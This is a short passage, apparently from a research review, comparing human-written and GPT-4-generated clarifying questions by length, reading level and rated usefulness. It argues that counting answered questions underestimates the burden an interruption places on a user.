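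The wording of a question also affects how much effort it takes to answer. In Siro and colleagues' comparison, questions written by people averaged 9.7 words and were readable at the level of a ten-year-old, while one method of prompting GPT-4 produced questions that averaged 23.5 words and were at college level. About 81% of the human questions needed only a yes or no, which is easy to answer but provides at most one bit of information. This may be partly why raters found them least helpful. The simulated crowd rated complexity, but that rating barely correlated with its overall score for a question (a rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.90 for usefulness). A developer who optimised questions for the overall score would therefore have little reason to keep them short.

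None of these figures measures the burden of an interruption. A user who has given an agent a long task and turned to other work has to notice the question, remember what the task was about, answer, and return to the other work. Counting answered questions misses most of that burden, so any penalty per question in a net score is still an assumption.
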